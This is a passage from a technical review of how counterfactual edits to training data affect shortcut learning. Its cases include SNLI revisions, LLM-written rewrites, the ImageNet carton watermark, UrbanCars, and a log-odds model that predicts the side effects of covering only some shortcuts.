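The core features can be divided into an edited part, with mean μ_r1, and an unedited part, with mean μ_r2. Like the shortcuts, the unedited part is uncorrelated with the label in the combined data, so training gives it a weight of zero. The model therefore loses some real evidence along with its shortcuts, and whether this is worthwhile depends on how much real evidence is left.

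Joshi and He measure a model's error as the average squared difference between its output and that of the robust solution, on test data where the shortcuts are unrelated to the label. Plain training has an error of 1/6. Write m for the squared length of μ_r1, which is the share of the core signal that the edits cover, since the whole has length 1. Their Proposition 1 states that incomplete edits do worse than no edits at all if

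m < (1 + √13)/6 ≈ 0.767

This figure appears too high. The proof treats the edited and unedited core features as uncorrelated, although both depend on the label. With the correlation included, the error after incomplete edits is 1/2 − m/(1 + m), which exceeds 1/6 only when m is below 0.5. This still supports a milder conclusion, that in this model edits have to cover at least half of the core signal to be worth making.

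Both thresholds depend on strong assumptions. The shortcuts must be exactly as predictive in training as the core features, every example must have an edited partner, and the edits must be exact. The shortcuts must also be uncorrelated with the label in the test. If the correlation reversed instead, plain training would do much worse, and the same calculation would put the threshold at 0.125. Incomplete edits are therefore more likely to help against a shortcut whose correlation is likely to reverse than against one whose correlation will only fade.

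### Training on one kind of edit and testing on another

To see whether real edits behave this way, Joshi and He sorted the revised SNLI pairs by the kind of change the worker made: swapping single words, inserting words, deleting words, replacing a phrase, changing a quantity, or adding or removing a negation. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 700 original pairs and their 700 revisions of one kind, and tested it on every kind. The baseline was the same model trained on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs. The table shows percentage accuracy, averaged over five training runs.

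| Training data | Word swaps | Insertions | Phrase replacements | Quantities | Negations | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word swaps | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions from 74.9 to 79.3 per cent but lowered it on negations from 69.3 to 55.0. It also helped with deletions, which makes sense because a deletion is an insertion in reverse. Training on phrase replacements transferred best, probably because that category includes many of the other changes.

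The 14-point fall on negations is less dramatic than it looks, because that test set has only 80 examples and the fall amounts to about 11 of them. When the researchers repeated the experiment with different random samples of the data, the gap was 9 points (57.8 against 66.8 per cent). The gap also depended on the proportion of edits in the training set. With 7,000 pairs, of which only a tenth were edits, training on insertions left accuracy on negations exactly at the baseline. But it also improved accuracy on insertions by less than a point, so diluting the edits removed most of the benefit as well as the harm.

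Training on one kind of edit sometimes improves accuracy on other kinds too. Joshi and He ran a similar experiment on BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Training on word swaps raised accuracy on every other kind of edit they tested, including from 69.0 to 80.8 per cent on phrase replacements. Training on negation edits did follow the predicted pattern, raising accuracy on negations from 62.6 to 72.9 per cent and slightly lowering it on word swaps and phrase replacements.

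The linear model also predicts that more varied edits should generalise better, and this held. The researchers kept the training set at 1,400 pairs, started with insertions alone, and added one kind of edit at a time. Accuracy rose on MNLI, an inference dataset that covers many genres and that the models had not trained on. Adding more edits of the same kinds helped less. On MNLI, the revised data beat ordinary SNLI data only while the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples. Beyond that size, ordinary pairs kept adding new kinds of evidence, while the workers kept making much the same changes. This would explain the negative result of Huang, Liu and Bowman, who used the full set of revisions.

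The effect of the revised data also depended on the model. BERT scored 60.2 per cent on MNLI after training on the revised data and 59.7 after training on ordinary data, which is no real difference. RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, scored 70.0 with the revised data and 73.8 with ordinary data. A model with more pretraining seems to learn more of the rare but useful evidence in ordinary examples, so it loses more accuracy when the edits make that evidence look irrelevant.

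### Edits that strengthened a shortcut

A worker who is paid per revision has a reason to look for the quickest change that flips the label. One quick way to turn an entailment into a contradiction is to insert "no", which Kaushik and colleagues list among the ten words workers most often added when revising hypotheses for this purpose. Revising hypotheses can therefore make a word like "no" a cue to the label, while revising premises can't, because the same hypothesis then appears under several labels.

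Negation was already correlated with contradiction in SNLI, and the revisions made the correlation stronger. Joshi and He found that most pairs whose hypothesis contained "no", "not" or "n't" were contradictions in the original data, and that the share was even larger among the revisions. They then tested models on MNLI pairs that contain a negation but are not contradictions. Models trained on ordinary data got 63.3 per cent of these right, and models trained on the revised data got 55.7 per cent. When the irrelevant phrase "and false is not true" was added to each hypothesis in another test set, accuracy was 57.5 per cent for models trained on ordinary data and 49.6 per cent for those trained on the revised data.

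The revisions also strengthened the link between word overlap and entailment. When more than 90 per cent of a hypothesis's words also occur in the premise, the pair is usually an entailment, and this was truer of the revised pairs than of the originals. The evidence that this affected the models is weaker than for negation. HANS, a test designed to catch models that rely on word overlap, includes pairs such as "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge", where the words match but the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. Models with either kind of training got less than 10 per cent of the non-entailment pairs in HANS right, so the test was too hard to show whether the revisions made models rely more on overlap.

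Label-flipping edits don't reliably protect against cues nobody has identified, because a human editor who doesn't know about a cue may well use it to make the edit.

### Language models as editors

Language models can now make such edits in large numbers. *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) includes a prompt with nearly the same instruction the IMDb workers received, to make the smallest change that flips a review's sentiment. Its sample edit replaces "fantastic" with "terrible" and "amazing" with "awful". If a model follows the sample closely, it will produce thousands of adjective swaps and little of the sarcasm and disappointed hope that people used. Joshi and He warn about this lack of variety.

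Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, avoids the problem of inserted negations by changing only the premise. The method starts from suspicious two-word phrases in SNLI's hypotheses, which it ranks with the score

log(count of phrase with label) × log(P(label given phrase) / P(label))

High-scoring phrases are common and strongly tied to one label. "Nobody is" occurs 1,784 times with the label "contradiction" and never with another, and 86 per cent of the hypotheses that contain "is sleeping" are contradictions. For pairs that contain such a phrase, GPT-5-mini rewrote the premise so that a different label applied. Two language models, one of them GPT-5-mini, had to approve each rewrite. In the finished pairs, each phrase appears equally often with its old label and with a new one.

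Román Jaimes used 14,631 of these rewrites, together with their originals, to train ELECTRA-Small, a small language model already trained on SNLI. Consistency, the share of pairs in which the model labels both the original and the rewrite correctly, rose from 63.5 to 81.0 per cent. Training on the rewrites and their originals alone lowered accuracy on ordinary SNLI by 5.3 points. Mixing in an equal number of random SNLI examples, newly selected for each pass through the data, reduced that drop to one point, from 89.4 to 88.4 per cent, without lowering consistency.

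The test rewrites, however, came from the same pipeline as the training rewrites and targeted phrases chosen in the same way. The test is therefore like the matching cells in the table above, such as insertions tested on insertions, where models trained on edited data nearly always do well. Román Jaimes reports no results on HANS, MNLI or rewrites by people, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to ignore listed phrases but doesn't establish whether it became better at inference.

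Human-written revisions can serve as a test that resembles machine-written training data less closely. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026), which studies label-flipping rewrites by language models in several languages, reports mixed results on such revisions. On XNLI, a natural language inference dataset translated into many languages, training on the rewrites made models less robust in English. But training on rewrites in several languages clearly improved results in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili, which have less training text.

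Alavi tested label-preserving rewrites instead and used HANS as the outside test. The language model Qwen2.5-7B received an MNLI pair, its correct label, and one of twelve instructions, such as raising or lowering the word overlap, adding or removing a negation, lengthening the hypothesis, changing names, or adding a distracting detail. A separate inference model filtered out rewrites that seemed to have changed the label. Alavi then trained BERT on equal numbers of rewrites from each instruction.

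Accuracy on HANS, where guessing would score 50 per cent, rose from 59.0 per cent after plain training to 64.7 per cent with the rewrites, while accuracy on MNLI hardly changed. Variants designed to pick the most useful families did no better. The improvement took 12,000 training steps; a run of 4,000 steps with a slightly different training objective reached only 59.4 per cent. Nearly all of the improvement came from the half of HANS where the hypothesis does not follow. Accuracy there rose only from 20.0 to 31.7 per cent, so the model still wrongly predicted entailment from word overlap in about two-thirds of those cases.

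The gain is also smaller than the difference between two laboratories' baselines. *UNMASK* (2026), a method that searches for shortcuts in text classifiers, reports 52.4 per cent on HANS for plain training of the same BERT model, 6.6 points below Alavi's baseline. But the gain is several times the variation between runs in Alavi's experiment, so it is probably real.

One reason the gain is so small is that the rewrites rarely covered the case that HANS tests. The model needed examples in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise but the hypothesis doesn't follow. At most 2.1 per cent of the accepted rewrites were of this kind. The instruction to raise the overlap did raise it, but seldom made it complete. A method designed to remove this specific shortcut did much better. It first fits a simple model to handmade measures of word overlap, then trains BERT to correct the simple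 model's errors. This reached 69.8 per cent on HANS and 58.5 on the difficult half, but lost 1.3 points on MNLI.

False accepts were also a problem. When a second inference model checked the accepted rewrites, it disagreed most often with the labels of those that lengthened the hypothesis or added a negation, at rates more than 6 percentage points above normal. A longer hypothesis makes more claims, and the premise may not support all of them. One of these two families, which were the most likely to damage the label, targeted a shortcut that SNLI's human editors had strengthened.

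Starting from a better model made more difference than any of the rewrites. DeBERTa-v3-base, a later model of similar design, scored 77.3 per cent on HANS after plain training and 79.3 with the rewrites. Qwen2.5-7B, which wrote the rewrites, scored 82.2 per cent when Alavi asked it for the answers directly. On ordinary MNLI pairs, however, it was about 11 points less accurate than BERT.

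## The ImageNet watermark and other cases of several shortcuts at once

The workers who revised SNLI's sentence pairs weakened some cues but strengthened the link between negation and contradiction. Editing photographs could have the same side effect, because one picture may contain several shortcuts, such as its background, a texture and a line of text. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) tested in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* whether countering one shortcut makes a network rely more on the others. They named the effect after the arcade game in which another mole pops up whenever the player hits one.

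### A watermark on the cartons

"Carton" is one of the thousand classes in the standard 2012 version of ImageNet. Many of its training photographs have a translucent watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, giving the name of a carton factory or a contact person there. The validation set, which researchers use as a test, has 50 carton photographs, and none of them has the watermark.

Li and colleagues report two signs of the watermark shortcut, though they do not say how they first noticed the watermark. ResNet-50 recognised only 48 per cent of the test images of cartons, compared with 76 per cent of test images overall. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's answer, also highlighted the watermark in the training photographs. The maps are hard to interpret because the watermark lies on top of the box, so a highlighted patch could mean that the network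 is using either one.

Editing the images gave clearer evidence. The researchers created ImageNet-W by writing the Chinese word for "shortcut" three times in translucent characters across the middle of every validation image. On these images, ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points, but its accuracy over all classes fell from 76.1 to 49.4 per cent, with errors such as labelling a goldfish "carton".

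Others had already found the watermark shortcut in one network before Li and colleagues described it as newly discovered. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) credits an earlier study with showing that VGG16, an older image network, used the watermarks to recognise cartons. That study used spectral relevance analysis, which maps the pixels behind each of a network's answers and groups similar maps, so a group that shares an odd highlight stands out. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) describes using this method to search ImageNet.

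*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), which introduced the technique, describes a similar case in Pascal VOC, another widely used collection of photographs. About a fifth of its horse pictures have a watermark in the lower left corner, according to *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020), and a classifier that had learned to rely on the watermark failed without it. The researchers who found this thought nobody had noticed the watermark in the several years the collection had been in use, although it was plainly visible.

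The 26.7-point fall in accuracy on ImageNet-W reflects more than the carton shortcut. The average probability that ResNet-50 gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 points, so most of the new errors were probably other wrong answers. Some may come simply from having writing across the picture. When the researchers used the English word "shortcut" instead, accuracy still fell by 6.4 points, although the carton class gained only 8 points. They also chose the Chinese text for ImageNet-W partly because it had the largest effect of the seven texts they tried. The Chinese numerals from one to six, which have simpler shapes, lowered accuracy by 6.1 points.

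Other classes may also respond to Chinese characters. *Mark My Words* (2023), which tested 20 ImageNet networks, suggests this as a reason for the general fall in accuracy. In GoogLeNet, an older network, as many as 285 of the thousand classes were sensitive to Chinese watermarks. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) reports that in a version of VGG-16, the filters that respond to the watermark also helped the network recognise safes, though it could do so without them.

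Larger models and models with more training data lost less accuracy on ImageNet-W. The models in the main comparison lost 10.7 points on average. OpenAI's version of CLIP lost 4.4 points but gained 12 on cartons. Those 12 points amount to six photographs, and the probability it gave to "carton" on carton pictures rose by less than two points, so the evidence that it uses this shortcut is much weaker than for ResNet-50. The shortcut is still a plausible explanation, because Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION, the web collection used to train some other versions of CLIP, and the same probability rose by 14 points in one of those versions.

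### Three edits on the same network

Li and colleagues compared edits for three shortcuts in ImageNet, one each for watermark, background and texture. For the watermark, they added random Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters to training images, in random sizes and places. For the background, they pasted each object onto a background from another class, much as Xiao and colleagues had done.

Style transfer can be used to counter the texture shortcut. Robert Geirhos and colleagues applied it to ImageNet in 2018, after finding that standard networks often classify a picture by its texture instead of its shape and so label a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. They created Stylized-ImageNet by repainting each training photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This keeps the outlines but replaces the original texture, so texture no longer predicts the label.

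Li and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-50, the layer that turns the network's internal features into a choice of class. The table gives the results of retraining on unedited images alone and on unedited images mixed with each kind of edit. The second column is accuracy on ordinary test images, in per cent. The last four columns are in percentage points, and figures nearer zero are better. The carton gap is the gain in accuracy on cartons when a watermark is added, and the background gap is the measure from ImageNet-9.

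| Edit in training | Ordinary accuracy | Loss with watermark | Carton gap | Loss on stylised images | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4 | 25.4 | 30 | 69.4 | 5.2 |
| Watermark | 76.3 | 5.8 | 14 | 69.3 | 5.3 |
| Texture | 75.9 | 25.9 | 36 | 64.0 | 5.7 |
| Background | 76.0 | 25.0 | 36 | 68.4 | 4.7 |

Each edit reduced the network's reliance on the shortcut it targeted. The watermark edit worked best, cutting the loss of accuracy over all 50,000 validation images from 25.4 to 5.8 points. The texture edit achieved much less, raising the share of stylised images the network recognised from 7 to about 12 per cent.

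The evidence that these edits strengthened other shortcuts is weak. With 50 test cartons, each photograph counts for two points, so the rise in the carton gap from 30 to 36 amounts to three photographs. If three photographs each changed in a random direction, all three would raise the gap one time in eight. Nine of the twelve existing methods in the full comparison raised the carton gap, but they share the same 50 photographs and baseline of 30. That baseline may be low, since the same network had a carton gap of 40 before its last layer was retrained. None of the nine methods exceeded 40.

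The broader measure, which covers all classes, gives no clear support either. The background edit slightly reduced the accuracy loss from watermarks, and the texture edit increased it by half a point. Li and colleagues also count the watermark edit's effect on backgrounds as an amplified shortcut, but the background gap grew by only 0.15 points, equivalent to about six of ImageNet-9's 4,050 test images.

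There are still reasons to expect a real effect. Changing the background leaves the watermark in place because it lies on the box, and style transfer can make faint characters stand out more. Retraining only the last layer may also hide large changes, good or bad. When a whole ResNet-50 was trained on stylised images, its loss on such images fell to about 4 points. By one measure, it relied on the watermark more than the ordinary network did, with a carton gap of 52 points instead of 40. By another, it relied on the watermark less, since its loss from watermarks over all classes was 17.3 points instead of 26.7.

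Deleting the watermarked photographs instead of editing them is hard because nobody has labelled them, and an automatic detector may work for English text but miss Chinese. Most of them also appear to come from Chinese shopping sites, so deleting them would leave fewer pictures from China, and the model could then do worse on Chinese scenes.

### UrbanCars

Li and colleagues obtained much stronger evidence from pictures they composed themselves. Each image in their dataset, UrbanCars, has a car in the centre, a scene behind it and a smaller object to its right. The task is to classify the car as an urban type, such as a sedan or hatchback, or a country type, such as a truck or van. The scene may be urban (an alley, a crosswalk) or rural (a forest road, a field road), and the object may also be urban (a fire hydrant) or rural (a cow).

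In the training set, the scene matches the car in 95 per cent of images, and the object independently matches it in 95 per cent. Both match in 90.25 per cent of images, only one in 9.5 per cent, and neither in 0.25 per cent. With 4,000 training images of each type of car, both cues are misleading in only ten images per type, according to *GRIT* (2025), a later study that uses the dataset. In the test set, every combination is equally common.

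Worst-group accuracy would mostly reflect the cases where both cues are misleading, so the researchers measured three gaps. Each is the accuracy on a mixture like the training data minus the accuracy on a harder set of images. The background gap uses images where only the scene is misleading, the object gap uses those where only the object is, and the combined gap uses those where both are. After plain training, ResNet-50 scored 97.6 per cent on the mixture, with a background gap of 15.3 points, an object gap of 11.2 and a combined gap of 69.2. When both cues were misleading, it classified only about 28 per cent of cars correctly, far worse than guessing.

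Some methods use labels for the shortcut instead of edited images. Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO), which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, gives more weight in training to whichever group has the highest error. Subsampling discards images until all groups are the same size. Li and colleagues gave these methods labels for the background, the object or both, and averaged the results over six runs. In the table, a negative gap means accuracy was higher on the supposedly harder images.

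| Labels given | Method | Ordinary accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Plain training | 97.6 | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Background | GroupDRO | 96.0 | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Background | Subsampling | 92.6 | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Object | GroupDRO | 95.7 | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Object | Subsampling | 93.1 | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| Both | GroupDRO | 91.6 | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
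| Both | Subsampling | 71.1 | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |

With background labels alone, GroupDRO reduced the background gap but widened the object gap to 26.9 points. The fair comparison is plain training that also uses background labels to decide when to stop, which had an object gap of 11.3 points. Two other methods had the same side effect, so all four methods strengthened whichever shortcut was unlabelled.

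Subsampling shows how this can happen. Making the four combinations of car and background equally common leaves 200 images of each, or 800 of the original 8,000. The background no longer predicts the type of car, but the object still matches the type of car 95 per cent of the time, and the network has far fewer images from which to learn what the cars look like. Subsampling with labels for both shortcuts fixes the imbalance but leaves only 80 images, which explains why ordinary accuracy dropped to 71.1 per cent.

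These changes are too large to be noise. The researchers report a test set of 500 images, while *GRIT* and *Inference Dynamics* (2026) report 1,000. Each of the first two gaps therefore depends on 125 or 250 harder images, and the 15.6-point increase under GroupDRO corresponds to about 20 or 39 of them.

With background labels, GroupDRO did worse on images where only the object was misleading but better on images where both cues were, with the combined gap falling from 68.5 to 56.5 points. A later section explains why. The effect was milder when the researchers retrained only the last layer, which raised the object gap from 11.3 to 13.6 points. This is another reason to expect only small changes in the ImageNet comparison.

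Ordinary augmentations can have large side effects too. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to the area each image covers. The background usually covers more of a picture than the object does, so mixing labels by area rewards the network for using the background. On UrbanCars, CutMix widened the background gap from 15.3 to 45.0 points. On Waterbirds, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 73.9 to 47.4 per cent.

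The evidence from image edits is milder. One method that Li and colleagues tested on UrbanCars greys out the car in some training images and replaces its surroundings with noise in others. It eliminated the object gap and raised the background gap by only 0.7 points, a difference of one or two test images.

Alavi ran a cleaner test in a 2026 preprint, disclosing extensive use of AI tools for its experiments and proofs. In a variant of Waterbirds, the background matched the type of bird 95 per cent of the time, and a translucent watermark matched it 90 per cent of the time. Randomising the background lowered accuracy from 97.3 to 93.5 per cent on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Randomising the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9 to 86.2 per cent on pictures where only the background was misleading. Each edit thus made the model rely more on the other shortcut, but accuracy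 in the worst group still rose from 66.5 per cent to 93.4 with the background edit, 85.8 with the watermark edit, and 98.2 with both.

### A separate output layer for each edit

Training one classifier on all the edits may give poor results if the edits can interfere with one another, so Li and colleagues propose a last-layer ensemble. The main part of the network turns every picture into features, which several output layers then use. On ImageNet, one output layer learns only from unedited pictures, one from stylised pictures, one from pictures with new backgrounds and one from pictures with added watermarks. Another classifier learns to recognise which edit a picture has undergone. For a new picture, this classifier estimates which kind the picture most resembles, and the corresponding output layer gets the most weight in the answer.

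On UrbanCars, the ensemble had gaps of 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, with ordinary accuracy of 96.7 per cent. On ImageNet, it reduced the carton gap to 10 points, the loss from watermarks to 6.2 and the background gap to 3.8, with little change in ordinary accuracy. A single output layer trained on all the edits together did almost as well on watermarks over all classes (a loss of 6.7 points), but its carton gap was 18 points and its background gap was 5.1. When the researchers averaged the output layers instead of weighting them, the loss from watermarks rose to 17.8 points and the carton gap to 36.

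The ensemble reduced reliance on texture less than on the other two shortcuts, and it recognised only about 15 per cent of stylised images. It also did not always help with cartons. In the largest model the researchers tried it on, the carton gap fell only from 30 to 28 points, a difference of one photograph. The loss from watermarks over all classes, however, fell from 3.5 to 1.1 points in that model.

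Separate layers may also be unnecessary when the edits are exact and can be combined. Alavi trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on UrbanCars images with both the background and the object randomised. The model's ordinary accuracy was 97.0 per cent. Its background gap was 0.2 points and its object gap was 1.9 points, and it did slightly better than usual when both cues were misleading.

The ensemble does not require a shortcut label for each image, but the designer must list every shortcut and supply an edit for each. If a picture contains a shortcut missing from the list, none of the layers has been trained to ignore it, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method may increase reliance on it. The three ImageNet edits did not improve accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newer set of test photographs for the same classes that does not target any particular shortcut. Accuracy was 63.5 per cent without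 the ensemble and 63.3 per cent with it.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) added watermarks in varied fonts, sizes and positions to ImageNet-9 and trained vision transformers on different combinations of cues. When tested on misleading cues, the model trained on pictures with informative backgrounds did worst, the one trained on watermarked objects without backgrounds did much better, and one trained with both cues fell in between. The watermark seems to have reduced the model's reliance on the background, which suggests that removing the weaker shortcut could strengthen the more harmful one. Zhao and colleagues inferred this from adding shortcuts, not from removing them.

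*SwordBench* (2026) also uses the name ImageNet-W, but for a test in which each class has its own watermark text. Its results therefore do not show whether newer models still associate Chinese watermarks with cartons.

Newer experiments on UrbanCars confirm that a method can reduce one gap and widen the other. Alavi repeated the test with Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to training examples that an early version of the model gets wrong. The background gap shrank from 8.3 to 1.2 points, while the object gap grew from 10.1 to 16.4. The size of that increase is uncertain because the object gap had a standard deviation of 4.7 points across the three runs.

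Larger models do not reliably avoid the problem. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 CLIP-like models on UrbanCars without training them on it. Each model compared the picture with short descriptions such as "a photo of a sedan car" or "a photo of a pickup car". The rank correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.68 on ImageNet but 0.05 in the worst group of UrbanCars. Two models with ImageNet accuracies of 83.1 and 83.0 per cent scored 86.4 and 31.2 per cent in their worst UrbanCars groups.

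In comparisons of models that differed only in size, the larger model did better in 12 cases and worse in 13. Size helped most when the scene and object both matched the car, which suggests that larger models are better at using context, including misleading context. The amount of training data predicted worst-group accuracy better than model size did, with a correlation of 0.41.

Sarridis and colleagues also report that models trained on one carefully filtered dataset averaged 78.7 per cent in the worst group, compared with 54.1 per cent for an unfiltered dataset of similar size. They attribute the whole difference to filtering, but the two sets of models also differed in design. Some of the errors may not come from shortcuts. For example, the country class in UrbanCars includes vans, but its descriptions mention only trucks, jeeps and pickups. The largest model in the study had 3.6 billion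 parameters, so the results do not cover the biggest systems of 2026.

UrbanCars is also limited to one task and two shortcuts, both known in advance, as *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) points out. That study tested large vision-language models on questions involving a wider range of spurious correlations, and the best model scored 37.9 per cent.

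## What happens when edits cover only some of the shortcuts

On UrbanCars, methods that addressed the background shortcut did worse on images where only the object was misleading, but better on images where both the background and the object were. Both results make sense if a classifier adds up the evidence from its cues, because the usual background had sometimes outweighed a misleading object, while a misleading background had made the error worse. Alavi works this out for a linear model, where summing the cues' contributions shows which inputs an edit will help or harm.

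### Adding up the cues

In the model, each photograph has one core feature and several shortcuts, and each of these cues suggests one of two labels. A cue that agrees with the correct label in a fraction p of the training examples has the weight

λ(p) = log( p / (1 − p) )

which is the log-odds of its agreeing. A cue that is right half the time has a weight of 0, one that is right 90 per cent of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 95 per cent of the time has a weight of 2.94. Logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a linear classifier, learns exactly these weights if it has unlimited data and the cues are independent of one another once the label is fixed. To find out how it will classify a photograph, add the weights of the cues that agree with the correct label and subtract the weights of those that don't. The classifier is right if the total is above zero.

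Randomising a shortcut makes it agree with the label half the time, so its weight in the sum becomes 0. The other weights stay the same.

Suppose that in the earlier example of tanks and trucks, the vehicle's build agrees with the label in 90 per cent of the photographs, since branches sometimes hide a turret, and the background and the light each agree in 95 per cent. The table gives the totals for photographs in which the build is clearly visible, calculated from unrounded weights.

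| Photograph | No edits | Background randomised | Both randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual background, usual light | 8.09 | 5.14 | 2.20 |
| Unusual background only | 2.20 | 5.14 | 2.20 |
| Unusual light only | 2.20 | −0.75 | 2.20 |
| Both unusual | −3.69 | −0.75 | 2.20 |

Without edits, any two of the cues outweigh the third, so the classifier recognises a tank in bright sunlight as long as the tank is in a forest. Once edits randomise the backgrounds in training, only the build and the light count, and the light has the larger weight. The classifier now follows the light in every photograph and labels the sunlit tank a truck. It gives the light no more weight than before, but it no longer uses the background, which had helped the build outweigh the light when the light was misleading.

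When both cues are unusual, the background edit raises the total from −3.69 to −0.75, which still gives the wrong answer. Adding the second edit makes every total in the table positive.

The edits also reduce accuracy on new photographs with the same correlations as the training data. In this example, accuracy is 98.8 per cent without edits, 95 per cent with the background randomised and 90 per cent with both background and lighting randomised. Without edits, the model could usually use the forest and the dull light to classify a photograph correctly when branches hid the turret.

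The total is always lowest for photographs in which every shortcut the edits don't cover disagrees with the label. That total is the core feature's weight minus the weights of those shortcuts, so covering another shortcut raises it, and worst-group accuracy can't fall. Other groups can still get worse. A group goes from right to wrong if the newly covered shortcut had been helping it and the group's old total was positive but no larger than that shortcut's weight. This happened to the sunlit tank in the example, whose total of 2.20 was smaller than the background's weight of 2.94.

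Alavi's preprint is recent and has a single author, and AI tools helped develop the theory and experiments. A second AI-based review checked the proofs. Readers don't need to trust this process much to accept the rule for logistic regression, because it follows from the familiar fact that the log-odds of independent pieces of evidence add up. In simulations with 100,000 examples each, the rule correctly predicted whether accuracy would rise, fall or stay the same in 99.4 per cent of 19,200 cases. The results for deep networks need more caution, since nobody else appears to have repeated those experiments.

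### When partial coverage is enough

Suppose the light agreed with the label in only 85 per cent of the photographs, giving it a weight of 1.73. Randomising only the background would then be enough to make the classifier right whenever the build was visible, because even in unusual light the total would be 2.20 − 1.73, or about 0.46. Randomising only the light would not be enough, because the background's weight of 2.94 would still exceed the build's 2.20.

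In general, the model classifies every group correctly if the core feature outweighs all the uncovered shortcuts combined. Covering shortcuts from strongest to weakest until this holds requires the fewest edits. In one of Alavi's simulations, three shortcuts agree with the label 95, 88 and 60 per cent of the time, and the core feature agrees 80 per cent of the time. Covering only the strongest shortcut made the model misclassify a group it had previously classified correctly, and left worst-group accuracy at zero. Covering the two strongest was enough for the model to classify every group correctly.

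Weak shortcuts can add up. Three uncovered cues that each agree with the label only 70 per cent of the time have a combined weight of 2.54, more than the weight of the vehicle's build. The condition also applies to shortcuts that nobody has named, so a developer can't confirm that it holds by checking a list of known ones.

The calculations so far assume that every training image is edited. If half the photographs keep their original backgrounds, the background still agrees with the label 72.5 per cent of the time and has a weight of 0.97. The sunlit tank in the forest then has a total of 0.22, so the classifier still gets it right. But when both cues are unusual, the total is −1.72, worse than the −0.75 from editing every image. Mixing in unedited images therefore reduces both the harm and the benefit. In Alavi's simulations with half the data edited, only 35 per cent of the predicted losses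 occurred. This may be one reason the ImageNet edits had such small side effects, since Li and colleagues mixed them with unedited pictures.

### Planted shortcuts in pictures of cats and dogs

Alavi tested whether deep networks behave like the linear model, using 8,000 small photographs of cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. A program added four artificial shortcuts: a white or black patch in the corner, a red or blue tint, a green or magenta border, and faint horizontal or vertical stripes. Each shortcut agreed with the label in 95 per cent of the photographs. Because the program had drawn the shortcuts, it could also edit them exactly and produce test images with any combination of them. Alavi trained a ResNet-18, a small image network, from scratch with each of the 16 possible sets of edits and repeated every experiment five times.

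Without edits, the network scored 99.2 per cent on ordinary test images and 0.0 per cent when all four shortcuts were misleading. When edits randomised all four, worst-group accuracy was 70.9 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary images fell to about 73 per cent, roughly what the network could achieve from the animals alone.

Covering three of the four shortcuts helped much less than covering all four. With only the tint left uncovered, worst-group accuracy was 20.5 or 27.4 per cent, depending on how Alavi trained the network. The animal was a weaker cue than any of the shortcuts, so even one uncovered shortcut could usually outweigh it.

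The side effects also mostly followed the rule. When an edit covered a shortcut that had been helping a group but not a misleading one, accuracy in that group fell by 32.7 points on average. Of the changes large enough to distinguish from random variation between runs, 97.6 per cent went in the predicted direction.

One prediction was wrong. In groups where the edits already covered all the misleading shortcuts, covering another shortcut should have made no difference, but accuracy fell by 8.5 points, mostly when the last shortcut was covered. Alavi's explanation is that the network often misread the animal but had still been getting the right answer from a helpful shortcut. The totals in the vehicle table leave out such cases because they were calculated as if the build were always visible.

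The experiment also shows an advantage of editing, which can create combinations of shortcuts that are missing from the training set, over methods that only reweight existing images. With four independent shortcuts, each misleading in 5 per cent of the 8,000 training images, the expected number of images in which all four are misleading is 8,000 × 0.05⁴, or 0.05, so there is probably nothing to reweight. Even with group labels, GroupDRO reached only 34.4 per cent accuracy in the worst group.

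In a second experiment, Alavi added four more small shortcuts (another corner patch, a mark in the centre, a stripe and a checkerboard texture) and randomised only the original four. There are 15 combinations in which at least one new shortcut is misleading and the original four are all helpful. Average accuracy over these 15 groups fell from 89.7 to 47.3 per cent. Eleven groups got worse and none improved. In the other four, only one new shortcut was misleading, and the three helpful new ones outweighed it.

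Accuracy fell similarly when the edits covered the new shortcuts instead, from 98.0 to 48.6 per cent on images where only the original shortcuts were misleading. Learning to ignore four shortcuts did not teach the network to avoid shortcuts in general.

Accuracy on an ordinary held-out test fell only from 99.9 to 99.2 per cent when edits covered the original four shortcuts, so that test would have given almost no warning. Worst-group accuracy would not have revealed the change either, because it was 0.0 per cent both before and after. Developers who edit some shortcuts therefore need to check accuracy on every group they can construct, including those that did well before.

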